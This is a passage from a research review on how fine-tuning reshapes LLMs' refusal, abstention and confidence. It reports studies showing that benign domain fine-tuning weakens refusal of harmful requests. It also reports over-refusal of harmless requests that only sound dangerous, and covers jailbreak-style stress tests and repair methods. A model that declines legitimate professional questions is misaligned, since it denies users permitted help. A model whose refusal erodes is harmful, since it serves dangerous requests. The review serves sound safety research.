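All three models abstained more often, although the training concerned safety. Almost all of Llama's extra abstentions replaced correct answers. It would have lost fewer correct answers by declining questions at random, so the training had not made it better at identifying questions it would get wrong. It also scored lower on a general knowledge test, which may explain part of the loss.

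Training only on abstention had a less consistent effect on safety. The refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 26 to 60 percent for Llama and from 35 to 55 percent for Qwen, but fell from 83 to 69 percent for Gemma. The neuron repair by Shi and colleagues, which made a medical model abstain more, also made it decline many more answerable questions. A stronger general tendency to decline would produce that pattern, but nobody measured how often the repaired model refused harmful requests.

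### The refusal direction after chat training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues found that chat training barely changed the truth direction but changed the refusal direction much more. When they added the instruct model's own refusal direction to the hidden states of harmless prompts, the model refused 100 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when they used the base model's direction.

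The contrast makes sense if chat training creates most of the refusal behaviour. Pretraining exposes a base model to many true and false statements but does not train it to decline requests. The difference between its hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts may therefore reflect only the prompts' subject matter. The study of feature drift in Gemma-2-2B found a similar gap using refusal directions built from dictionary features.

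Domain training usually starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests, and the old direction comes from that model. The 8 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a chat model is specialised for medicine.

### Harmless training and the drift of refusal

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how far the refusal direction moves when a chat model is trained further. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with LoRA on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues. At several points during the ten passes through the data, they re-estimated the direction at every layer and computed its cosine similarity with the original.

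The direction drifted in all three models, with the sharpest change in the first pass. In the two Llama models, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen, it was greatest in the middle layers, though the late layers also moved a lot. The models also refused far fewer plainly harmful requests, as two sets of 110 requests show:

| Model | Refused on AdvBench | Refused on CatQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98% → 69% | 100% → 64% |
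| Llama-3-8B | 96% → 59% | 89% → 50% |
| Qwen2-7B | 97% → 62% | 91% → 41% |

The scoring was based on set phrases, so a harmless reply without one counted as a failure to refuse. But a separate judge also rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and its average rating rose from between 1.0 and 1.5 before training to between 1.7 and 2.6 afterwards.

Drift and weaker refusal could both be side effects of some other change. To test whether drift was a cause, Du, Fan and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged movement along the original refusal direction $r$:

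$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l,j} \left| r^{(l)} \cdot h_j^{(l)} - r^{(l)} \cdot h_{j,\text{original}}^{(l)} \right|$$

The sum covers every layer $l$ and every answer token $j$. If a token's score along $r$ was 2 before training and is now 1.5, it adds 0.5. Movement perpendicular to $r$ adds nothing.

With a mild penalty, the refusal direction drifted less and Llama-2 refused 87 percent of the requests in both sets. Its accuracy on the reasoning task stayed at 66 percent. Llama-3's refusal rates improved less, to 69 and 64 percent. These results support the view that drift causes some of the loss, but they don't show whether the refusal direction is special. Penalising movement along a random direction would show that.

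With 1,000 safety examples added to its training data and no penalty, Llama-2 did even better, refusing about 95 percent of both sets. For plainly harmful requests, a developer may therefore gain more from a small amount of safety data than from controlling the geometry.

### Training on medical exam questions

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests after training on a professional subject. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from the medical exam MedQA, then gave it three sets of harmful requests. It refused 62 to 67 percent of them. The comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, but in another experiment in the paper, the same model initially failed to refuse 7 percent of harmful requests, so its original refusal rate was probably above 90 percent.

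The medical content was probably not the cause. The same model had refusal rates of 61 to 66 percent when trained on school mathematics and when trained on general instructions. Something common to all three runs, such as the training method or the lack of refusal examples, seems a more likely cause.

Their own method, RefusalGuard, freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to its hidden states. It penalises the part of each edit that falls in a small subspace related to refusal:

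$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \left\lVert P\,(h_{\text{edited}} - h) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $P$ keeps only the component of an edit in that subspace. If the first of two coordinates represents refusal, an edit of (0.3, 2) has a penalty of 0.09, while an edit of (2, 0.3) has a penalty of 4. The model can still change a lot, but mostly in directions unrelated to refusal.

After MedQA training with this method, the model refused 95 to 96 percent of the harmful requests. It answered 77.5 percent of the medical questions correctly, compared with 79.2 percent for LoRA. Part of the improvement in refusals could come from learning edits instead of changing weights. But in a separate comparison on the same model, adding the penalty to such edits reduced failures to refuse from 41 to 12 percent, so the penalty itself evidently helps.

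Asif and Amiri also report that the refusal subspace rotates and harmful requests activate it less strongly as refusal declines. They measured this mainly in models deliberately trained on a few harmful examples. These measurements show how refusal can weaken, but are not evidence that the same rotation happened during MedQA training.

The behaviour that harmless data teaches may affect refusal more than the data's subject does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless training weakens refusal when it teaches a model to answer requests it used to decline, because the model can then start answering harmful requests too. In their experiments with three Llama and Qwen instruct models, ordinary harmless data caused comparatively modest losses in refusal. This result is more reassuring than those after MedQA training, possibly because the data and training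 settings differed.

If they are right, medical data could be riskier than its harmless content suggests. A cautious general model may decline a legitimate question about overdoses, and a medical dataset will train it to answer. This is an inference, since their experiments did not use medical training data. Developers could check for the risk by giving the general model the training questions before they train it and counting how many it declines.

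### Medical, legal and financial models

The broadest evidence on professional models comes from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They tested five public models: medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2-7B chat, and medical and financial versions of Gemma-2-9B instruct.

For each specialised model and its general parent, they estimated candidate refusal directions at many layers and prompt tokens, then chose the one that controlled refusal best. The table shows where the chosen direction was before and after specialisation, with token positions counted from the end of the prompt. It also shows the specialised model's refusal rates on 100 plainly harmful general requests and on harmful requests from its own field.

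| Model | Layer | Token from end | General requests refused | Requests in its field refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Llama-2 | 14 → 13 | 1st → 5th | 100% | 71% |
| Legal Llama-2 | 14 → 12 | 1st → 2nd | 100% | 83% |
| Financial Llama-2 | 14 → 12 | 1st → 5th | 100% | 92% |
| Medical Gemma-2 | 31 → 21 | 1st → 1st | 99% | 80% |
| Financial Gemma-2 | 31 → 31 | 1st → 5th | 79% | 28% |

In every model, the chosen direction moved to another layer, another token or both. Some of the smaller moves may be noise. Chhabra and colleagues chose among many candidates using 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, so different prompts could easily reverse the ranking of two neighbouring layers with nearly equal scores. Repeating the selection on the general model with different prompts would show how often this happens.

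How far the refusal direction moved is a poor guide to how well refusal survived. The direction moved by ten layers in the medical Gemma model, yet that model refused 99 of the 100 general requests. In the financial Gemma model it stayed in the same layer, but that model refused the fewest requests of any kind. A monitor at the original layer might fail in the medical model, even though the model's users would notice little change in refusal.

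All three Llama-2 models refused every general harmful request, but the Llama-2 that Du, Fan and colleagues trained on reasoning and dialogue refused only 69 percent of a similar set. Both groups started from the chat version of the same model, so the starting model does not explain the difference. The training data, length of training and scoring of replies could all contribute.

Testing a specialised model only on general harmful requests can also be misleading. The medical Llama-2 refused all of these, but only 71 percent of harmful medical requests. Specialisation may have weakened refusal mainly within medicine, or Llama-2 may have had this weakness before medical training, because harmful medical requests can resemble legitimate questions. Chhabra and colleagues do not report refusal rates for the general models before specialisation, so their results cannot show which explanation is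 correct.

### Which refusal direction works in a specialised model

If the refusal signal has moved, the specialised model's own direction would seem the natural choice for strengthening refusal. Chhabra and colleagues tried both directions in the medical Llama-2. They changed the weights of one layer so that its output $h$ gained more of whatever it already had along the chosen direction $r$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r \cdot h)\,r$$

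Suppose $r$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 0.5. An output of (2, 3) becomes (3, 3), while an output of (0.2, 3) becomes (0.3, 3). The adjustment requires no further training and gives a much larger push to requests that already activate the refusal signal than to those that barely do.

The medical model already refused all plainly harmful requests, so its refusal rate on them could not improve. The directions differed only on stress tests, which use prompts designed to defeat refusal. The last column gives the results for the hardest of these.

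| Direction strengthened | At layer | Plain requests refused | Refused in the hardest stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 69% |
| General model's | 13 | 100% | 96% |
| General model's | 14 | 99% | 80% |
| Medical model's | 13 | 100% | 75% |
| Medical model's | 14 | 99% | 73% |

The best combination used the general model's direction at the layer where the medical model's direction was found. The base model's direction showed the opposite result after chat training. This contrast suggests that specialisation preserved much of the mechanism that chat training created.

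The advantage has limits. Moving the general direction between adjacent layers 13 and 14 changed the result by 16 points, so the method is sensitive to small choices. In a milder stress test, where the unmodified model refused 98.6 percent of requests, every modification made the results slightly worse. Chhabra and colleagues report this comparison of directions only for the medical Llama-2.

### Why the general direction worked better

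Chhabra and colleagues tested at layer 13 whether specialisation had damaged one refusal direction more than the other, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They first measured how far apart the two groups' average scores were along each direction at the last token of the prompt, relative to the spread within the groups. This separation was weaker in the medical model than in the general one along both models' directions and along a third that the researchers estimated on separate prompts. The medical model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the loss of separation was not specific to either refusal direction.

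They next measured how strongly the layer writes along each direction, meaning how much its weights add to the hidden state along that line when the prompt is harmful. This fell by about a quarter for both directions. To locate the cause, let $W_1$ and $x_1$ be the general model's weights and inputs at this layer, and $W_2$ and $x_2$ the medical model's. The loss then splits exactly into two parts:

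$$r \cdot W_1 x_1 - r \cdot W_2 x_2 = r \cdot (W_1 - W_2)\,x_2 + r \cdot W_1\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The first part comes from changes to this layer's weights and the second from changes to its inputs. For example, if a layer had a single weight of 2 and a single input of 4, its output would be 8. If the input fell to 3 and the weight stayed the same, the output would fall by a quarter to 6, entirely because of the input.

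The medical model was close to this case. Almost none of the loss came from the weights of layer 13, so earlier layers must have been supplying it with a weaker signal. Examining only the layer where refusal is easiest to read would have missed the cause. Strengthening the direction at layer 13 therefore compensates for the loss without undoing the change that caused it.

Both directions had weakened by similar amounts, so neither measure explains why the general direction worked better. Chhabra and colleagues explain the difference with a third measure, selectivity. Their full method, SPECTRA, updates the layer to strengthen only the part of its output that harmful requests activate most. Selectivity is the strength of the update's response to harmful requests divided by the strength of its response to harmless ones, so a value of 1 means that it responds equally strongly to both.

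At the last token of the prompt, the update was strongly selective for harmful requests when it used the general model's direction, but only weakly selective when it used the medical model's. At the fifth token from the end, where the researchers had found the medical direction, it was hardly selective with either. The last token matters most because the model predicts the first word of its reply from there, so strengthening the general direction pushes the model towards refusal mainly when the request is harmful.

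The difference between the two directions may depend more on token position than on which model supplied them. The general direction came from the last token and the medical one from the fifth from the end, so the comparison changes two things at once. A fairer test would estimate the medical model's direction at the last token too. If that direction worked as well as the general one, the selection procedure had picked an unhelpful position. The selectivity measurements also use the restricted update in SPECTRA, whereas the stress-test comparison strengthened the whole output along each direction.

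The general model's direction was also useful in the other specialised models. After the full SPECTRA repair, the medical Llama-2's refusal rate for harmful medical requests rose from 71 to 88 percent. The legal model's refusal rate in its field rose from 83 to 94 percent, and the financial Gemma model's rose from 28 to 93 percent. Accuracy on most professional tests changed little, and the largest drop was about 2 points.

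The repair also caused few unnecessary refusals. On 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset, the refusal rate rose by at most 1.3 percentage points in any model. But professionals ask harmless questions that sound much more alarming than these. A toxicologist may need to know a fatal dose, and a defence lawyer may need to know how a fraud worked. Testing the repaired models on such questions would show whether they refuse legitimate professional requests.

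## How fine-tuning changes the probabilities a model gives its answers

When a specialised model answers instead of declining, the probability it gives the answer is the easiest sign of doubt to read, because the model already computes it. Fine-tuning can raise this probability without making the answers more accurate. This tends to happen when the training data repeats what the model already knows, when the model learns from human preferences, or when training rewards only correct answers. Moderate fine-tuning on exam questions has instead reduced overconfidence in several models that were badly overconfident beforehand.

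### What the probability of an answer measures

For each possible next token, the model computes a score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model gives the four options of an exam question logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their probabilities are about 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent. Doubling the logits to 4, 2, 0 and 0 raises the top option to 85 percent. The ranking stays the same, so the model picks the same answer and its accuracy doesn't change. If it is right on 61 percent of questions like this one, it was well calibrated before the doubling and is overconfident by 24 percentage points afterwards.

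A model's internal signal of doubt is distinct from the probability it gives an answer, since the signal may have little influence on the logits. The confidence a model states can also differ from that probability. For example, it can write that it is 70 percent sure of an answer to which it gave a probability of 99 percent.

In free text, the probability also depends on wording. A model may put all its probability on one diagnosis but split it between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) makes the general point that generation probabilities measure how likely a text is, not how likely it is to be correct. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

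### Why training keeps raising confidence

Fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$ for a correct answer $y$. Multiplying all the logits by a factor $s$ shows how this affects their overall scale. At $s = 1$, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\left(-\log p_y\right) = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

The sum is the average logit, weighted by probability. If the correct answer has the highest logit, the average is below $z_y$, the rate is negative, and a larger scale always reduces the loss. In the example, the average is 1.45 and the top logit is 2. Doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.49 to 0.16, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.02. The effect weakens as the correct answer's probability approaches 100 percent, but it never disappears.

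Higher confidence raises the loss on questions that the model gets wrong. If the second option were correct, the first doubling would raise the loss from 1.49 to 2.16. Over many questions where each option is correct as often as its original probability implies, doubling raises the average loss from 1.05 to 1.27, so cross-entropy favours calibrated probabilities. But once the model answers every training question correctly, higher confidence lowers the loss on all of them. The model will still get some new questions wrong, and it will be too confident about those.

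### Familiar and unfamiliar training data

If this reasoning is right, familiar training data should cause more overconfidence than unfamiliar data. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), using an instruction-trained Llama3-8B and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Before training, they sampled the model's answers to sort the questions into known and unknown. They then built six training sets of equal size, in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the questions were known.

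Calibration worsened as the share of known questions grew, and replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to harm it. Accuracy followed no regular trend. The pattern also appeared on questions from other datasets, in Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. It held when the researchers trained Llama3-8B on the medical dataset MedMCQA, with the questions rewritten so that the model had to produce the answer itself.

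The changes in accuracy and confidence during training fit the cross-entropy explanation. When the model was trained on known questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing. When it was trained on unknown questions, the two rose together. Training on known questions also left average confidence above 85 percent for both right and wrong answers, whereas training on unknown questions left a clearer gap between them. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC at step 600 of 0.77 for known questions and 0.85 for unknown ones, so training on known questions seems to make confidence both too high and less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

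Deleting the known questions is not a reliable cure. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, another science set, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues therefore keep all the data and treat the two kinds differently, in a method called CogCalib. It counts a training example as known if the model's current loss on it is below a threshold, which it re-estimates as training proceeds. Known examples then get an extra term that discourages high confidence:

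$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + I\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$$

Here $I$ is 1 for known examples and 0 for unknown ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. One version uses label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct answer and spreads the difference over all the options. With four options and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 92.5 percent for the correct option and 2.5 percent for each of the others. If the model already gives the correct option more than 92.5 percent, the smoothed target reduces its confidence.

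The table compares ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of Llama3-8B with the label-smoothing version of CogCalib.

| Trained and tested on | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CogCalib | ECE, ordinary | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 85.6% | 0.112 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% | 81.6% | 0.165 | 0.048 |
| Winogrande, small | 78.0% | 80.1% | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| Winogrande, medium | 84.5% | 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.041 |
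| BoolQ | 90.1% | 90.2% | 0.095 | 0.020 |

Wang and colleagues report that expected calibration error (ECE) for Llama3-8B fell by an average of 57 percent. Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. In the model trained on MedMCQA, ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.088 on health questions and from 0.226 to 0.141 on law questions, which is still considerable overconfidence. Applying the extra term to every example reduced accuracy, apparently because the model needs the full training signal to learn unfamiliar material.

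The benefit of unfamiliar data is compatible with the finding that unfamiliar facts encourage guessing, because a model that guesses can still be perfectly calibrated. If it gives each guess a probability of 30 percent and is right 30 percent of the time, its ECE is zero, but a user who sees only the text gets a plausible wrong answer seven times in ten. CogCalib doesn't change this, because it adds no "I don't know" answers to the training data.

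The length of training probably matters too. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts harmed the model most once it had memorised them. The model then answers those training questions correctly, so cross-entropy training should raise its confidence on them as it does on familiar ones. Unfamiliar data may therefore help calibration only while the model is still learning it. Researchers could test this by training models for longer on unknown questions.

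### Neurons that scale confidence

Models also contain components that adjust the scale of the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how one kind, called entropy neurons, works. Each neuron in the last layer adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the hidden state. A normalisation step then rescales the hidden state to a standard size, and an output matrix converts it into logits. Entropy neurons have large vectors, but these point in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, so they hardly affect the logits directly. They do make the hidden state longer, however, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it.

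In a two-coordinate example, the output matrix uses the first coordinate of the hidden state and ignores the second, and normalisation divides the state by its length. The state (3, 0) becomes (1, 0). If an entropy neuron adds 4 to the second coordinate, the state is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so the first coordinate becomes 0.6 after normalisation. All the logits shrink to 60 percent of their size. Logits of 4, 2, 0 and 0 become 2.4, 1.2, 0 and 0, and the top answer's probability falls from 85 to 67 percent, though it is still the most likely answer.

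To test this mechanism in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, first normally and then with the normalisation scale frozen. Freezing the scale removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in larger models, up to Llama-2-7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium reduced the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by over 3 percent. The loss changed by only 0.1 percent. In a version of the model without normalisation, disabling them changed neither.

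If fine-tuning weakened entropy neurons, confidence would rise and accuracy would stay about the same. Du and colleagues looked for such a change in the Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B families. They took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output vectors in each model, then chose the ten with the most uniform direct effect on the logits. Between 8 and 10 of these were the same before and after general chat training. In the shared neurons, a measure combining vector size and this uniformity usually differed by less than 1 percent. They concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain why chat models differ from base models in confidence.

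That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the comparison covers only the neurons' output weights. How much a neuron adds to the hidden state also depends on how strongly it fires, which depends on its input weights and on earlier layers. In the example above, suppose chat training stopped the neuron from firing but left its output vector unchanged. The neuron would look identical in the comparison, but the top answer's probability would rise from 67 back to 85 percent. The refusal signal in a medical Llama-2 weakened in a similar way, through changes in a layer's inputs rather than its weights.

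A better test would record how strongly the shared neurons fire in both models on the same questions. Researchers could then set these neurons' activations in the chat model to their base-model values and see whether confidence falls. Stolfo and colleagues also describe a second kind of neuron, which shifts the output towards or away from the general frequency of each word, but Du and colleagues did not compare those. Their result does make it unlikely that chat training changes confidence by replacing the entropy neurons or rewriting their output vectors.

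### Chat and preference training

Chat training changes a model's confidence, whatever the mechanism. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-trained versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. With identical prompts, the trained versions were 3.7 percentage points more accurate on average, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.131 higher. Putting the question in their expected chat format added another 0.027. The increase from training alone ranged from 0.02 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama to 0.32 in the smallest Gemma, so the average is a poor guide to any one model. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that calibration also worsened in every language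 tested, including some unlikely to appear in the training data.

Several stages of training seem to harm calibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined Olmo2, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage, and found that every stage after pretraining harmed calibration on trivia questions. The paper also tested using the base model's probabilities to measure confidence in the chat model's answers. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, using the base model's average token probability reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031.

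A linear map from the chat model's final hidden states to those of the base model, followed by the base model's output layer, recovered nearly the same confidence from the chat model itself, with an ECE of 0.039. Much of the information behind the better-calibrated probabilities had therefore survived chat training. On Natural Questions, a harder set, the map only reduced ECE from 0.453 to 0.249. On a medical model, this method could reproduce the earlier model's low confidence in facts the medical model has since learned, a weakness it would share with model stitching.

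Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace the overconfidence to preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and marks the one that people preferred. If 70 percent of people prefer reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, a calibrated model would give $y_w$ 70 percent of the probability that the two share. Preference training often pushes that share much higher:

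$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse, in which a fine-tuned model favours one answer much more strongly than people do, spreads to multiple-choice exam questions. They say the model then puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

To correct this, they did more fine-tuning on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, and applied the loss only to the answer letter. They compared this with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant chosen using separate labelled questions. A constant of 2 would undo the doubling in the first example.

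| Preference-trained model | Accuracy before → after fine-tuning | ECE before | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 62.3% → 64.1% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.4% → 44.8% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 62.1% → 66.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3% → 65.1% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant, removed between 40 and 60 percent of the error. It would have removed nearly all of it if preference training had only multiplied every logit by the same number, so the training evidently changed the logits in other ways too.

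Xiao and colleagues then trained the models on the text of the questions as well. Accuracy on new questions from the same three sets rose to between 60 and 85 percent, but ECE was higher than after the first method, even with an added penalty for miscalibration. Without the penalty, accuracy reached 90 percent and calibration was poor. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a model above some critical accuracy can no longer be perfectly calibrated, though they don't know what that accuracy is for any real model. On ARC-Challenge, however, the two methods were about equally accurate, so overfitting to the three question sets could explain both the extra accuracy and the extra confidence.

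### Reinforcement learning and the decision token

Developers often train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and earns 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong guess loses no points, so this training gives the model no incentive to express doubt.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon, compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models. They trained each model on 500 examples, either common-sense questions or messages to classify as safe or unsafe. The reinforcement method, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Confidence is the probability of the decision token, the letter or label that ends the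 response. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy first and ECE second:

| Test | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
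| XSTest (not trained on) | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

GRPO lowered ECE slightly, mainly because accuracy rose while confidence stayed close to 100 percent. To find out why confidence stayed so high, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each question from the models before fine-tuning. Depending on the model and task, 95 to nearly 100 percent of the decision tokens had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model produces, and these models produced almost none with moderate confidence.

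Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer. The decision changed to match the new reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They conclude that when the model generates the decision token, it extracts the conclusion of the reasoning without evaluating whether that conclusion is right.

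Any remaining uncertainty may show up in which line of reasoning the model follows. The overall probability of an answer $a$ averages over every possible chain of reasoning $r$:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

If 70 percent of a model's reasoning chains lead to B and 30 percent to C, the overall probability of B is about 70 percent, even though the model gives the final letter a probability of 99 percent in every chain. A hospital that reads only the final letter's probability would miss this disagreement. Sampling several chains would reveal it but take more compute.

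Reinforcement learning can also narrow the variety of a model's answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that rewarding only correctness can lead a model to put much of its probability on a single output. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), the entropy of each token in Qwen2.5-3B fell almost to zero during GRPO training. Constraints that kept the model closer to its starting point prevented this and gave better calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO on mathematics raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO also reduced the difference between the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned to right and wrong responses.

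The method in the last column of the table trains the decision token separately. An added term pushes the token's probability towards 100 percent when the answer is right and towards an even split between the options when it is wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes adding a calibration score to the reward. If the score subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), a model with a 60 percent chance of being right loses 0.40 on average when it reports 100 percent confidence and 0.24 when it reports 60 percent. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* instead reserves two tokens, uses their relative probability only as a measure of confidence, and trains that measure directly against whether the answers were right. This improved both accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code.

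### Which conditions push which way

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved calibration in Xiao's and Yaldiz's studies, but in Wang's study it left Llama3-8B with an ECE of 0.10 to 0.21. The starting point explains part of the difference. Xiao and colleagues chose poorly calibrated models, and the Qwen3 models initially gave almost all their decision tokens a probability near 100 percent. When confidence starts that high, each training question the model gets wrong lowers it sharply. Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models only with each other, so their results show which training data leads to worse calibration, but not whether fine-tuning made calibration worse than before.

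Overfitting is the other likely factor. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune models on small sets of labelled texts, such as news articles to sort by category. The models' decisions became much better, but their probabilities overfitted the training data. Adding a calibration step after fine-tuning improved both the decisions and the probabilities, as long as developers did not simply fit it to the same examples. Temperature scaling was often too simple, and a correction that could also shift each category separately worked better.

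Fine-tuning for a profession is therefore most likely to improve calibration when the general model is already overconfident, the data includes many questions it gets wrong, and training stops soon after accuracy on new questions levels off. Many passes over familiar material will probably make calibration worse, as will a final stage of preference training or training that rewards only correctness. The evidence comes mostly from models with up to 13 billion weights answering short questions, so these are only expectations for a large legal or medical model. A developer can easily check them by recording accuracy and average confidence on unseen questions throughout training. In Wang's experiments, the warning sign was confidence that kept rising after accuracy had stopped improving.

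## Specialist models compared with the general models they came from

Developers rarely publish how a specialist model's confidence changed during training, but researchers can estimate the effect of specialisation by giving the same questions to the specialist and to the general model it came from. The few such comparisons have had mixed results. A medical version of Llama-3.1-8B was more overconfident about medical vocabulary than the general model, while MedGemma-27B was slightly less overconfident than Gemma-3-27B on the Spanish residency examination. Of seven scientific models, four gave the words they wrote a lower average probability than their general models did, and three gave them a higher one.

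### Why the parent is the right comparison

A specialist and an unrelated general model can differ in size, age, pretraining data and chat training as well as professional training, and all of these can affect the result. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), legal models built on outdated base models did worse than most recent general models at predicting which statute or charge applied to a case. This doesn't show that legal training did harm, because the outdated models might have done even worse without it.

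Comparing a specialist model with a related model other than the one it was trained from can be misleading. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction training alone usually raises expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a base model has an ECE of 0.05, its chat version has 0.18, and a medical model trained from the chat version has 0.15. The medical model's ECE is 0.10 worse than the base model's, but 0.03 better than the chat version's.

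Researchers also need to test both models in a matched pair with the same questions, prompt format and measure of confidence. Even then, the comparison shows the effect of the whole training recipe unless they train a control model on general text to isolate the effect of the professional material.

### A medical model that overuses the label "jargon"

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a medical model, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, on terms from health records. In one task, the models chose a term's definition from five options. In the other, they decided whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. The correct answer was yes for half of the terms.

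The general model was more accurate than UltraMedical on both tasks, scoring 76.1 percent against 74.1 percent on definitions and 58.8 percent against 53.1 percent on jargon judgements. The difference on definitions is within the margin of error, and it shrank to 0.3 points when the prompt no longer told the models to act as a clinical assistant. The difference on jargon was between 4 and 9 points under every wording tested, but neither model did much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

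UltraMedical was also more overconfident than the general model on both tasks. On high-confidence answers, its accuracy fell well short of its confidence, while the general model's accuracy stayed closer to its confidence. Keng and Sun show this in a chart but don't give values for expected calibration error (ECE). The definitions task provides clearer evidence because the two models had similar accuracy on it.

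These results don't mean UltraMedical is worse at medicine in general. Its documentation, Tsinghua C3I Lab's *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*, reports that it scored 76.8 on a collection of medical question sets, compared with 71.4 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A hospital that chose the model for its exam results could still find its confidence less reliable on another medical task.

The errors on the jargon task follow a striking pattern. These are the terms on which only one of the two models was right:

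| | Term was jargon | Term was not jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Only the general model was right | 1 | 367 |
| Only UltraMedical was right | 196 | 1 |

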